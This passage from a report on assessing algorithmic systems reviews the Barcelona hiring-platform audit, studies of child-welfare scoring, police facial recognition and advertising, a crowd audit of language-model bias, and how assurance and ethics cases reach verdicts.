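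| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The gaps vary by sector too. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The same calculation as before gives a ratio of about 0.46, much lower than the ratios in the table. In healthcare, the gap favored women. Their share rose by 4.9 points from 70.7%, which gives men a ratio of about 0.78. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change.

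The agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

Candidates with degrees and other higher qualifications were shortlisted at a rate at least 40% lower than high-school graduates. Employers may have wanted entry-level staff, or analysts may have passed over people who seemed overqualified. Either would affect women more, since they made up around 60% of several of the higher education groups but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate.

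The data set included no one over 55, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio cannot reveal this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell offers three possible explanations: older people never registered, searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or someone removed them from the data set. Their complete absence suggests a rule in the software or the data rather than the separate choices of many analysts, but the records cannot confirm this.

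The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also halved over those years, from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. If the ratio between the sexes had stayed the same, the halving alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's shortlisting rate improved relative to men's. However, the 2017 baseline is weak because the records cover only the last four months of that year.

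### What the agency could not learn from its vendor

TalentClue did not share its matching rules, the weight of each ranking signal or any fairness tests with the agency or the auditors. Neither knew whether the platform looked for exact words, similar words or similar meanings. The agency therefore could not tell whether a qualified candidate ranked low because of her experience or because she had described it in unusual terms.

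Galdón-Clavell rightly treats this lack of information as a finding, because the agency was responsible for a service it could not fully examine. She recommends that public bodies require documentation, test results and operational data in the purchase contract. By contrast, WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) reports that InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform, built a trial dashboard that shows employers how visible different groups of candidates are. A vendor can evidently provide some of this information without publishing its code.

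The vendor was responsible for only part of the problem. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did so, which keywords they used, or why they rejected people. Full access to TalentClue's code would not have recovered this information.

The opacity also limits what the auditor can claim. In describing the risks at stage 4, she states that systems trained on past hiring reproduce its biases. That may be true of some systems, but she had no evidence that TalentClue trained its platform on past hiring.

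### How well the figures support the conclusions

The data do not cover candidates' skills, experience or qualifications for a particular job. The figures would be the same whether the men shortlisted for full-time work had more relevant experience or analysts favoured them. Galdón-Clavell says she cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

She argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which vacancies to match them to. This goes too far, because candidates may state the hours they want in their profiles, and analysts may consider this when they draw up the shortlist.

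Splitting the records by one factor at a time also does not control for the others. A technology company employs receptionists as well as engineers, so a pay gap within the technology sector may still reflect differences in occupation.

The audit contains more than 50 comparisons between groups, and Galdón-Clavell describes no correction for this. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 50. But each of the main results would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising if there were no real gap, so a false positive at that level would be unlikely even among 50 comparisons.

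Those tests treat every record as independent, but records from the same person are not. This matters most for small groups. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, less than a third of men's, but they had only 285 records, perhaps from far fewer people. Galdón-Clavell calls this result indicative rather than conclusive. She also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. But the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates was only 0.518%. At that rate, the agency would forward one or two of 285 records on average, and there would be more than a one-in-five chance that it forwarded none.

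Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. Suppose the same is true of full-time jobs, and that the remaining records divide equally between men and women. The gap would disappear if all the missing records belonged to women and about 16% of them were shortlisted. This is unlikely, so some gap probably remains. But if only 10.3% of those women were shortlisted, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates would rise from 0.758 to the 0.80 benchmark. The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ratio falls below the benchmark.

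**Figures that sit awkwardly together.** Several of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile:

- If 24% of about 497,000 records lack gender, some 378,000 have it. Yet the paper gives more than 240,000 records for men and more than 240,000 for women.
- The overall shortlisting rate for men is 11.89%, but it is no higher than 9.45% in any salary band. An average cannot exceed all its parts, so many records may lack a salary.
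- The youngest candidates have the highest discard rate of any age group, at about 13%. The overall rates for men and women are above 35%.
- The paper lists 242 records for candidates from outside the EU and says that 0.077% of them reached employers. That would be a fifth of one record.
- Women's share of hires is a central result, although the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

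Different subsets of the data might explain some of these discrepancies. The discrepancies do not show that the main ratios are wrong, but readers would need the number of records behind each percentage to check. The result for hires is the most doubtful because the paper does not say how many hires there were, and a small number could hide a real difference. With 1,000 hires, for example, the margin of error around the ratio of 0.93 would run from about 0.83 to 1.06.

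FINDHR, an EU research project on discrimination in hiring software, funded the audit on conditions that limited it to bias. The audit therefore covered much of the decision chain but few kinds of harm. Galdón-Clavell identified privacy and governance as possible risks but did not assess them, and she did not test whether the platform found suitable workers.

She also founded and runs Eticas, as WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) notes, and the firm could profit from the continuous monitoring that the paper recommends. This is a reason to have someone else check the data, but it doesn't justify dismissing the findings.

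### Whether a narrow audit would have passed the system

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York City's would have compared registrants with hires, found no significant difference and declared the system non-discriminatory. Nobody carried out such an audit, and the result she predicts depends on which step the auditor measures.

New York's formula applies to the step that the tool influences, so an auditor in Barcelona might well have compared shortlisting rates instead of hiring rates. If the overall shortlisting rate in 2017 was 18% and the gap was 6.5 points, the ratio for women was about 0.7, below the benchmark. By 2022 it would have been about 0.87, above the benchmark. Galdón-Clavell writes that an audit in 2017 would have reported a large gender gap. A narrow audit might therefore have caught the problem in 2017 but missed the gap that remained in 2022.

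New York's law might not have covered the platform at all, because the analysts reviewed its results and drew up the shortlists themselves.

Her broader argument holds despite these objections. New York's rule does not require auditors to split results by salary, working hours or age, so auditors who examined shortlisting could still have missed the gap in full-time jobs and the absence of people over 55. She does not give yearly figures for full-time or mid-salary jobs, so it is unclear whether those gaps were still as wide in 2022.

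### What a deployer has to log

An assessor can only measure a chain whose steps left records. For a service like Barcelona's, the deployer would need to keep:

- **The search:** the date, analyst, keywords, filters and software version, with a list of everyone eligible and everyone the platform returned, in order.
- **The candidate:** a code that stays the same across vacancies, so that an assessor can count people as well as records, and the person's qualifications and experience at the time.
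- **The decisions:** the date of every change of status, who made it, and a short reason for each rejection.
- **The outcome:** whether the employer interviewed, made an offer and hired, and whether the candidate accepted.
- **Group membership:** sex, age and, where the law allows, origin, with separate entries for people who declined to answer and people nobody asked.

An assessor could use the first and third of these to begin separating the platform's effect from the analyst's. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible, the platform returns 60 men and 45 women, and the analyst shortlists 20 men and 15 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75 for the platform and 1 for the analyst, so the gap arose in the search. The assessor would then check the keywords and filters, because the analyst chose those too.

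The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk hiring systems from December 2027. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the deployer may have little to keep unless its contract gives it a copy.

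The six-month minimum is also too short for the analysis in Barcelona, which needed five years of records to show that the gap was narrowing. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, but does not specify its length. A simple keyword filter may not be subject to these duties, because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

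Automatic logs do not supply demographic data, and EU privacy law restricts the use of some of it, such as ethnicity. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the 2026 amendment to the Act lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment does not require them to look for bias. WIDE+'s *Refining regulation policy and governance for more effective mitigation of intersectional discrimination* (2025) describes how researchers in the FINDHR project tried to reduce the privacy risk with multi-party computation. In this method, several organisations jointly calculate a result, such as a group's shortlisting rate, without any of them seeing an individual's answers.

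A deployer may still prefer not to keep records that could help someone sue, but the American guidelines make missing records a risk too. If an employer has not kept the required data and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labour market, the EEOC and other enforcement agencies may infer that its selection process had an adverse impact. Even if the EEOC withdraws its part of the guidelines, a city that pays for a hiring service could write a similar presumption into the contract.

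## Studying the people who use the system and those it affects

Barcelona's records show that analysts shortlisted a smaller share of women than of men for full-time jobs, but they don't explain why. The analysts may have trusted the platform's ranking, overruled it on instinct, or known something about the candidates that nobody had recorded. To find out, an assessor has to watch the analysts work, interview them, or change what the platform shows them. Candidates may also know of harms that the assessor didn't think to measure.

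### Matching the method to the question

| What the assessor wants to know | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often staff follow or override the output | Override logs | A log rarely contains the real reason |
| What staff do outside the software, such as asking a colleague | Observation | People may behave better while someone watches |
| How behaviour changes when the output changes | Field experiment | Experiments on high-stakes decisions may be unethical |
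| Why people act as they do | Interviews | People forget, or give the answer that makes them look good |
| Which harms nobody thought to measure | Workshops with affected people | Those who attend may differ from those who stay away |
| What goes wrong between assessments | Public reporting, such as a complaints line | People can report only the harms they notice |

An override rate, the share of alerts that staff ignore, doesn't show whether they ignore the right ones. Suppose two hospital wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct, and the nurses on each ward act on 40. On the first ward, those 40 include 18 of the correct alerts. On the second, they include eight, the number expected if the nurses chose at random. Both wards override 60% of alerts, but only the first ward's nurses are distinguishing correct alerts from false ones. To tell the wards apart, the assessor needs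 to know what happened to the patients whose alerts the nurses ignored, as well as those whose alerts they acted on.

The assessor should also repeat the measurement, because nurses who check every alert in the first month may have stopped by the end of the year.

### Swapping people's advertisements

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) defines a sociotechnical audit as a test of the software's outputs combined with a user audit, in which the assessor varies what the software shows people and observes how they respond. This is narrower than sociotechnical assurance because it leaves out the organisation and anyone the software affects who doesn't use it.

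The study tested the method on online advertising, which relies on the premise that personalised advertisements work better. It recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of the 402 people who set up the study's browser extension, 244 completed both phases.

In the first week, the extension recorded the advertisements each person saw. In the second week, it paired people at random and replaced each person's advertisements with those meant for their partner. After each week, participants answered a survey in which they rated the advertisements from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

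| Average rating | Own advertisements, week 1 | Partner's advertisements, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling that the advertisements represent them | 4.10 | 2.77 |

Personalised advertisements therefore did better, though people were only lukewarm about them. Interest fell more among women (1.34 points) than men (0.93), so ending personalisation might be worse for some groups than others.

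The study also found that participants adapted to their partner's advertisements. After a week of seeing them, participants rated their interest in such advertisements 16.9% higher than before the swap, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam, Pandit and colleagues infer that much of the success of targeting may come from repeated exposure, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

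The evidence is weaker for adaptation than for the initial drop. No comparison group kept its own advertisements for both weeks, so something else about the second week or survey could have changed the ratings. In their statistical model, the researchers found no significant overall difference in interest between the two weeks and did not test whether ratings of partners' advertisements changed differently from ratings of people's own.

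The study also covered only one desktop browser, so participants probably kept seeing their usual advertisements on their phones. Participants clicked on 123 of about 315,000 advertisements, far too few to show whether targeting sells more products.

An auditor who looked only at the software's output could have counted who received which advertisements, but could not have measured either effect on people. But few assessors can experiment this freely. Lam, Pandit and colleagues point out that the journalists who audited a bail and sentencing algorithm could not have asked judges to rule on real defendants using several algorithms. A safer option is to give staff closed cases, some with deliberately altered scores, and see which scores they question. Staff may take more care in an exercise than on a busy day, so the assessor should compare the results with the override logs.

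### When child-welfare staff disagree with a score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a model in 2016 that scores calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff see the score and decide whether to investigate the family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how staff responded when a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

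This evidence is useful because both the errors and the decisions were real. It shows that staff in one office could often tell that something was wrong, presumably because they had other information about the family. Staff who see only a score would not have that information to check it against.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) combined records of four years of the county's decisions with interviews. The model alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, but with the staff's decisions the disparity was 9%. In interviews, staff described looking at the whole situation and allowing for the model's limitations, which suggests how they reduced the disparity. Neither the records nor the interviews show that the staff's decisions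 were better for the children, since staff could have reduced the disparity and still missed some children who were in danger.

Families have different concerns from staff. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including agency employees, service providers and families involved with child-welfare services. Participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from general distrust of the existing system. A more accurate model would not remove that distrust, and testing the model's scores would not have revealed it. The workshops can't show how common this distrust is among all families, but an agency can learn from them that it needs to explain and justify more than the software.

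### Scoring police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, wrote 41 yes-or-no questions for judging how police in England and Wales use this and similar technology. She drew them from legislation, a court ruling, official guidance and research, and revised them after speaking to 35 people from police organisations, government, universities and campaign groups. She applied them to two trials of live facial recognition and one of a phone app that officers use to identify someone in front of them. The table gives the number of "yes" answers.

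| Part of the audit | Example of a question, shortened | South Wales, live cameras, 2017–19 | London, live cameras, 2016–19 | South Wales, phones, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (19 questions) | Are there clear limits on who can be on the watchlist? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (5) | Did police publish a test of accuracy across demographic groups before use? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
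| Human decision-making (8) | Is there evidence that officers check matches reliably? | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (9) | Can an ethics committee veto the project? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (41) | | 3 | 1 | 7 |

All three trials failed to meet what Radiya-Dixit considers minimum standards. For example, South Wales Police used live cameras at a peaceful protest against the arms trade without assessing whether they might deter people from protesting. The phone trial did better, partly because the force first tested the app with volunteers and required officers to train.

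Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee that the decision is reliable. Only 24% of the software's matches in the South Wales live trial were confirmed as correct, and 19% in London. Officers reviewed each match and approached some of the people whose matches they accepted. Where an approach settled the person's identity, the officers had been right 69% of the time in South Wales and 36% in London.

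Police forces often publish a false positive rate instead, which can make the same performance look excellent. In Radiya-Dixit's example, cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, of which seven are wrong. The false positive rate is 0.07%, because it is the seven errors divided by all 10,000 people scanned. But an officer who acts on a match has a 70% chance of approaching the wrong person.

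A question scores zero if the public cannot find the answer, so a low total can reflect bad practice, secrecy or both. Police in London tested their software for bias but kept the results private, so they scored zero for it. The rule is defensible for judging public accountability, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much harm a police force did.

Every question also has equal weight, with no partial credit. Translating documents into immigrants' languages and making them accessible to disabled people together earn one point, the same as clear limits on the watchlist. Radiya-Dixit suggests adding weights and partial credit in future.

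The first case was also bound to score badly, because several of the legal questions come from *Bridges*, the 2020 ruling in which the Court of Appeal found the South Wales live trial unlawful. She refined other questions after trying them on all three trials, so the trials could not test the questions independently. She also supports a ban on police facial recognition in public places, and says that her opposition to technologies that infringe human rights shaped the audit. Each score comes with an explanation, so readers can check her reasoning.

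The audit has a more basic gap as a study of people because it includes no interviews with those whom officers stopped. It relies on public documents to assess whether police consulted the public. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) later published the audit as a conference paper, with the same conclusion about the three trials.

South Wales Police brought back its live facial recognition cameras in April 2023, after a study that found "no risk of bias", according to the headline of ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). But the software's bias and performance take up only three of the 41 questions in the audit published by Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. The Centre made a similar point in response to tests by the National Physical Laboratory. It welcomed the new information about safe settings, but noted that London's earlier trials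 had used a setting that would have worked less well for Black people. It also wanted police to study the effect on policing and communities.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans that would answer more of the criticisms. They include a specific law, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology. The government credits a public consultation for the changes, and there is no evidence that the Cambridge audit caused them. The government is also paying to triple the number of camera vans. As evidence of success, it cites 173 arrests during a pilot in Croydon but does not say how many people officers stopped by mistake.

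### What a crowd chooses to investigate

An assessor who finds more disparities than anyone has time to investigate could ask the public which matter most. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested this with language models acting out imaginary people of different races, genders and political views. Each character chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. Because the researchers searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, the 506 they found show that such disparities exist but not how common they are.

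They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from a set of 306 and asked which case in each pair deserved priority for a bias review. The participants made 8,010 choices.

Participants did not generally give larger disparities higher priority. The correlation between a disparity's size and its priority was weak for political views (0.26) and close to zero for race (0.04) and gender (0.06). Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. One possible reason is that many participants thought race should make no difference, so even a small racial gap seemed wrong.

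That suggests a crowd can notice things a ranking by size would miss. But the participants' explanations show that some people judged a disparity by whether it fitted their own stereotypes, which is a serious weakness. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the model portrayed women as frightened, while another thought the behaviour was realistic. Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall, even though some contained extreme differences. In one, every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

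Individual participants also agreed only slightly more often than chance, choosing the same case 52.9% of the time. When their choices were combined, 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 if the choices had been random. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look first. But a low rank doesn't mean a case is harmless, because participants had to choose one case from every pair and never said whether either was harmful.

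*Beyond Bias Detection* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of public judgement. In the study, 110 people evaluated 13 government systems that use algorithms to inform decisions. They applied their own ideas of fairness consistently while adjusting to the details of each case. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, since people can reason consistently from stereotypes as well as from principles.

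### Difficulties with taking part

Lam, Pandit and colleagues lost about two-fifths of the people who set up their software, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or unworried about privacy. In the crowd audit, 45% of participants were liberal and 23% conservative. Neither group of researchers claims that its participants represent the public. For a deployment, including the people most exposed to harm matters more than representing the public. A hospital that surveys 500 former patients could still miss those who speak little English, so it should recruit some of them directly, with an interpreter.

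The advertising study paid participants $10 for each of three short tasks and let them delete any data they did not want to share. Taking part is riskier for families under investigation by a child-welfare agency, who may fear that criticism will count against them. An assessor can pay these families, keep their names from the agency, and use existing complaints before asking anyone to repeat a painful story.

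An organisation can invite outside opinion without acting on it. South Wales Police had an ethics committee during its live trial, but 63% of those at its meetings belonged to the force. London's ethics panel was more independent but could only advise. Radiya-Dixit sees a possible trade-off, since a committee close to the police may have more influence but less independence. In Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*, officials describe several channels for outside opinion. One is a group with members from the community and young people's organisations, whose views can reach a board chaired by the elected police commissioner. To judge whether such channels have any influence, an assessor should ask for a list of what participants recommended and what the organisation changed, with reasons for each refusal.

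Ragnedda and Ruiu would require European public bodies to involve affected groups when they assess systems with serious consequences. This would stop organisations from skipping the step, but an official who has already signed the contract could hold the required meeting and ignore what people said. Consultation is more likely to matter before the purchase, when the body can still decide not to buy the system.

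*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces social scientists' audits of housing and job discrimination to a tradition in which researchers often worked with the communities concerned. Some scholars say later audits moved away from that tradition.

Different people gave opposite interpretations of 31 cases in the crowd audit. In a workplace, conflicting accounts may both be true. If day nurses call an alert helpful and night nurses call it useless, this may be because fewer physicians are available at night. Averaging their answers would hide the most useful finding, so the assessor should report both accounts and look for what differs between the shifts.

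Open interviews at two hospitals may cover different subjects, which makes the sites harder to compare. A fixed list of questions, like the police scorecard, makes comparison easy but can miss a problem nobody put on the list. An assessor can combine the two approaches by asking everyone the same ten questions and leaving half of each interview open.

### When testimony can carry a conclusion

The strength of qualitative evidence depends on what the assessor wants to conclude from it. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. If a nurse demonstrates that muting one alert silences the alerts for every patient, the assessor doesn't need a survey to report the fault.

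Interviews are also good at finding problems that affect a sizeable minority. If 10% of nurses have had a certain problem, and the assessor interviews 20 nurses chosen at random who answer honestly, the chance of hearing about it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But interviews with so few people are a poor way to measure how common the problem is. If two of the 20 nurses mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Even these estimates are unreliable if the assessor chooses interviewees for convenience or lets a manager choose them.

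Testimony is much stronger when a different kind of evidence supports it. Suppose several nurses say they ignore alerts towards the end of a shift. If the logs show that the response rate falls from 70% in the first hours to 30% in the last, the two sources support each other, because the nurses had no influence over the logs, which contain no opinions. If the rate does not fall, the assessor should find out whether nurses are acknowledging alerts without acting on them before deciding that anyone is mistaken.

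The assessor should also interview people likely to disagree with the emerging conclusion, such as nurses who like the alert, and report what they say. Two people should analyse the interview notes separately, as the researchers did with the crowd's explanations, and keep a record that links each finding to anonymised passages. Another assessor can then check whether a finding is based on what ten people said or on one memorable quotation.

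People's accounts alone cannot establish what caused an outcome. Nurses who believe that an alert has saved lives cannot observe what would have happened without it. Their accounts can explain how the alert might help, and a comparison like the one at Stanford can show whether it did. But an organisation should not wait for that comparison when a harm is serious and easy to prevent. If three patients independently report that staff dismissed their symptoms because the screen showed a low score, the hospital can tell staff that same day not to rely on the score alone, and then find out how often this has happened.

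## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

An assessor of the hospital alert may end up with an accuracy figure, a list of hazards, 20 interviews and a folder of training records. A percentage and a nurse's account have no common unit, so instead of adding the items up, the assessor can write down which claim each one supports and how those claims together support a verdict.

### How an assurance case works

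An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the approach to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Industries including rail, nuclear power, aviation and medicine now use the method.

A case has five parts:

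- The top claim is the conclusion that the assessor hopes to support.
- The context defines its terms and limits.
- The sub-claims are the things that must be true for the top claim to hold.
- The evidence supports each sub-claim.
- The stated doubts are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence too weak.

Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The context specifies the pump's design and which uses are routine, and defines "adequately safe" as having reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The sub-claims cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developer then looks for reasons to doubt the case and finds that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. The sub-claims omit this hazard, so the case needs a fourth sub-claim.

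A doubt rebuts a claim if it is evidence that the claim is false, and undercuts the claim if it shows that the evidence offered for it does not support it, although the claim may still be true.

Hawkins also separates evidence about a hazard from evidence about how far to trust other evidence. In a case for the hospital alert, response times belong in the main argument, while a record showing that trained staff checked those times goes in a separate "confidence argument". Management documents can therefore make a measurement more believable, but they can't replace a missing one.

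### A case for the hospital alert

In the imaginary hospital from the hazard analysis, nurses can mute the alert for a whole shift. The top claim is that, on the four general wards, the alert helps staff reach patients who are getting worse, without endangering other patients. The context fixes the software version, the threshold of 65, the ward procedure and the staffing, and it includes both day and night.

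| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the software catches at least 20% of deteriorations | A test on the hospital's own records found 21% | The records are a year old |
| Response: a nurse and a physician meet at the bedside within 30 minutes of at least 90% of alerts, by day and by night | They did so after 186 of 200 alerts (93%) | All 200 alerts came in the daytime |
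| Checks: nurses check patients without an alert as often as before | Times in the patient records | Some checks may have been hurried |
| Workload: alerts do not delay other patients' medicines by more than 15 minutes | Observation of 20 shifts | Nurses may work faster when watched |
| Control: staff can switch the alert off within ten minutes | A successful drill | The drill took place on a weekday |

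The top claim does not say that the alert saves lives, which would need a comparison like Stanford's.

A nurse tells the assessor that colleagues mute the alarms at night. This undercuts the Response claim, because daytime figures cannot support a claim about nights. The assessor asks for the night records. Of 80 alerts, nurses muted 48, and staff held the meeting on time after only 24, or 30%, so the Response claim is false.

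The top claim needs all five sub-claims, so it fails as worded. The hospital no longer has grounds for its claim about nights, though that doesn't prove that the alert harms anyone. The Detection claim still stands, but the Workload claim also becomes doubtful, because nurses may be muting alarms that interrupt more urgent work.

Hawkins notes that an operator may have to restrict or halt a system while dealing with a new doubt. Here, switching the alert off at night would also lose the 24 timely meetings. A better temporary measure is to leave the alert on but have nurses check every patient at fixed times, as if there were no alert. Meanwhile, the assessor can support a narrower claim covering only daytime. The hospital can then adopt the limits on muting from the hazard analysis and measure the night response again.

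*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has refuted each doubt about the case or accepted it as a remaining risk. Doubts could multiply without end, and the consultancy Synoptix warns of "paralysis by analysis" in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*. Hawkins advises assessors to concentrate on doubts that could seriously threaten the case.

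The hospital also needs a record of each doubt, or the next manager may repeat the mistake. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose a standard card for this. A card for the night alarms would state who found the problem and how, which wards and hours it affects, why it matters, what the hospital did, what risk remains and when to look again. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two case studies and left user testing for future work.

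### Ethics cases and the trial of Dora

An alert could be safe and still be unfair to some people. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template with a broader top claim, that using the system is ethically acceptable. The paper defines this as use to which nobody affected could reasonably object.

The template uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports all four. The assessor makes three tables, listing the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group of people. The argument about justice then compares the groups in three steps:

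1. No group may bear risks without any benefit, receive only a minimal benefit without compensation, or have its autonomy unduly limited. If the organisation cannot correct such a problem, it should not deploy the system.
2. The system must not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the remaining trade-offs and propose changes until they can all accept the result.

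Agreement can come with conditions. In Porter and colleagues' hypothetical driverless taxi service, a city might have to publish air-quality data, reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed level, and compensate human taxi drivers.

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial of the template on a real system, Dora. Dora is an automated voice agent that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. In an earlier study, it flagged 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged and cleared 86% of those the specialist would have cleared.

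After four workshops on Dora, the team concluded that existing safeguards dealt with many of the risks to patients, but that risks to clinicians had received less attention. If Dora takes the simple cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out faster. They could also be blamed for the results of a system they had little say in adopting. Patients who speak little English may get worse service. The team suggested offering a human call instead, giving patients a number to ring with concerns, and clarifying who is responsible for what.

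These findings are useful but interim. The people in the workshops also wrote the paper, and three of them worked for Ufonia, Dora's developer. They planned to include patient representatives and front-line clinicians later. The paper does not report whether anyone adopted the suggestions or whether the suggestions helped. The trial shows that a team can use the template to find neglected questions, but it does not show that using the template makes a system fairer.

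*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a safety case for a different kind of AI, one that scores bids for contracts, a task with no agreed right answers. The evidence came from a test on 200 synthetic bids, which compared how closely the AI agreed with a human reviewer against how closely two human reviewers agreed with each other. This is a sensible test when nobody knows the right score, but it can't detect a prejudice that the AI and the reviewers share.

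The wider evidence for the value of safety cases is also "poor", according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method themselves. They found little systematic research on whether the money for safety cases would do more good if spent on other safety work.

### Three ways to conclude

An assessor can turn the sub-claims into a verdict by calculating a weighted score, setting minimum thresholds, or writing a reasoned opinion with conditions.

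**Weighted score.** Suppose the assessor scores the alert after learning about the muted alarms, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10.

| Sub-claim | Weight | Score out of 10 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| Response | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Checks | 20% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Workload | 20% | 8 | 1.6 |
| Control | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.7 |

The alert passes easily. It would still pass, with a total of 7.1, if the Response score were zero and nobody ever came to the bedside, even though the alert would then be useless. A second hospital that scored 7 on everything would rank lower, with a total of 7.0, despite having no serious failing.

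The weights also imply an exchange rate between unlike things. Kaas and colleagues point out that health benefits, professional skills and limits on autonomy have no common scale. Choosing a weight of 20% doesn't create such a scale, and a different weight could reverse the ranking of two hospitals.

If every sub-claim must meet a minimum threshold of 5, the first hospital fails and the second passes. No amount of accuracy can make up for nurses not responding. Porter and colleagues' rule that no group may bear only risk works the same way.

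The difference also matters when developers build limits into a model. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes two ways to make a model respect a limit, such as a maximum gap between two groups' rates of missed illness. One is to add a penalty for breaches during training, but if the penalty's weight is small, better accuracy can outweigh it. The other is to force the model back within the limit whenever it strays outside, and only this method treats the limit as a minimum requirement.

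One weakness of thresholds is that a response rate of 89.9% fails while 90.1% passes, although patients would notice no difference. Assessors should also set minimums only for essential requirements, because otherwise one minor flaw can decide the verdict, as under Kim and colleagues' worst-grade rule.

The assessor might give a **reasoned opinion with conditions**, such as: "The alert is acceptable by day. At night, nurses must check every patient at fixed times whether or not there is an alert. The hospital must measure the night response again within 60 days, or this opinion lapses." The hospital can see from this what it must do, which it could not see from a score of 7.7. But the assessor has more discretion, and a lenient one could turn every failure into a condition that nobody enforces.

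For a system that can seriously harm people, the best approach is for the assessor to check the essential minimums first, then write an opinion on the rest that gives each condition a deadline and a named person responsible for it. A score can still help a hospital track its own progress.

### Confirmation bias

People who build a case for a system may look for evidence that it is safe and neglect evidence that it is not. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's findings that the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet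 "missed the key dangers". Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

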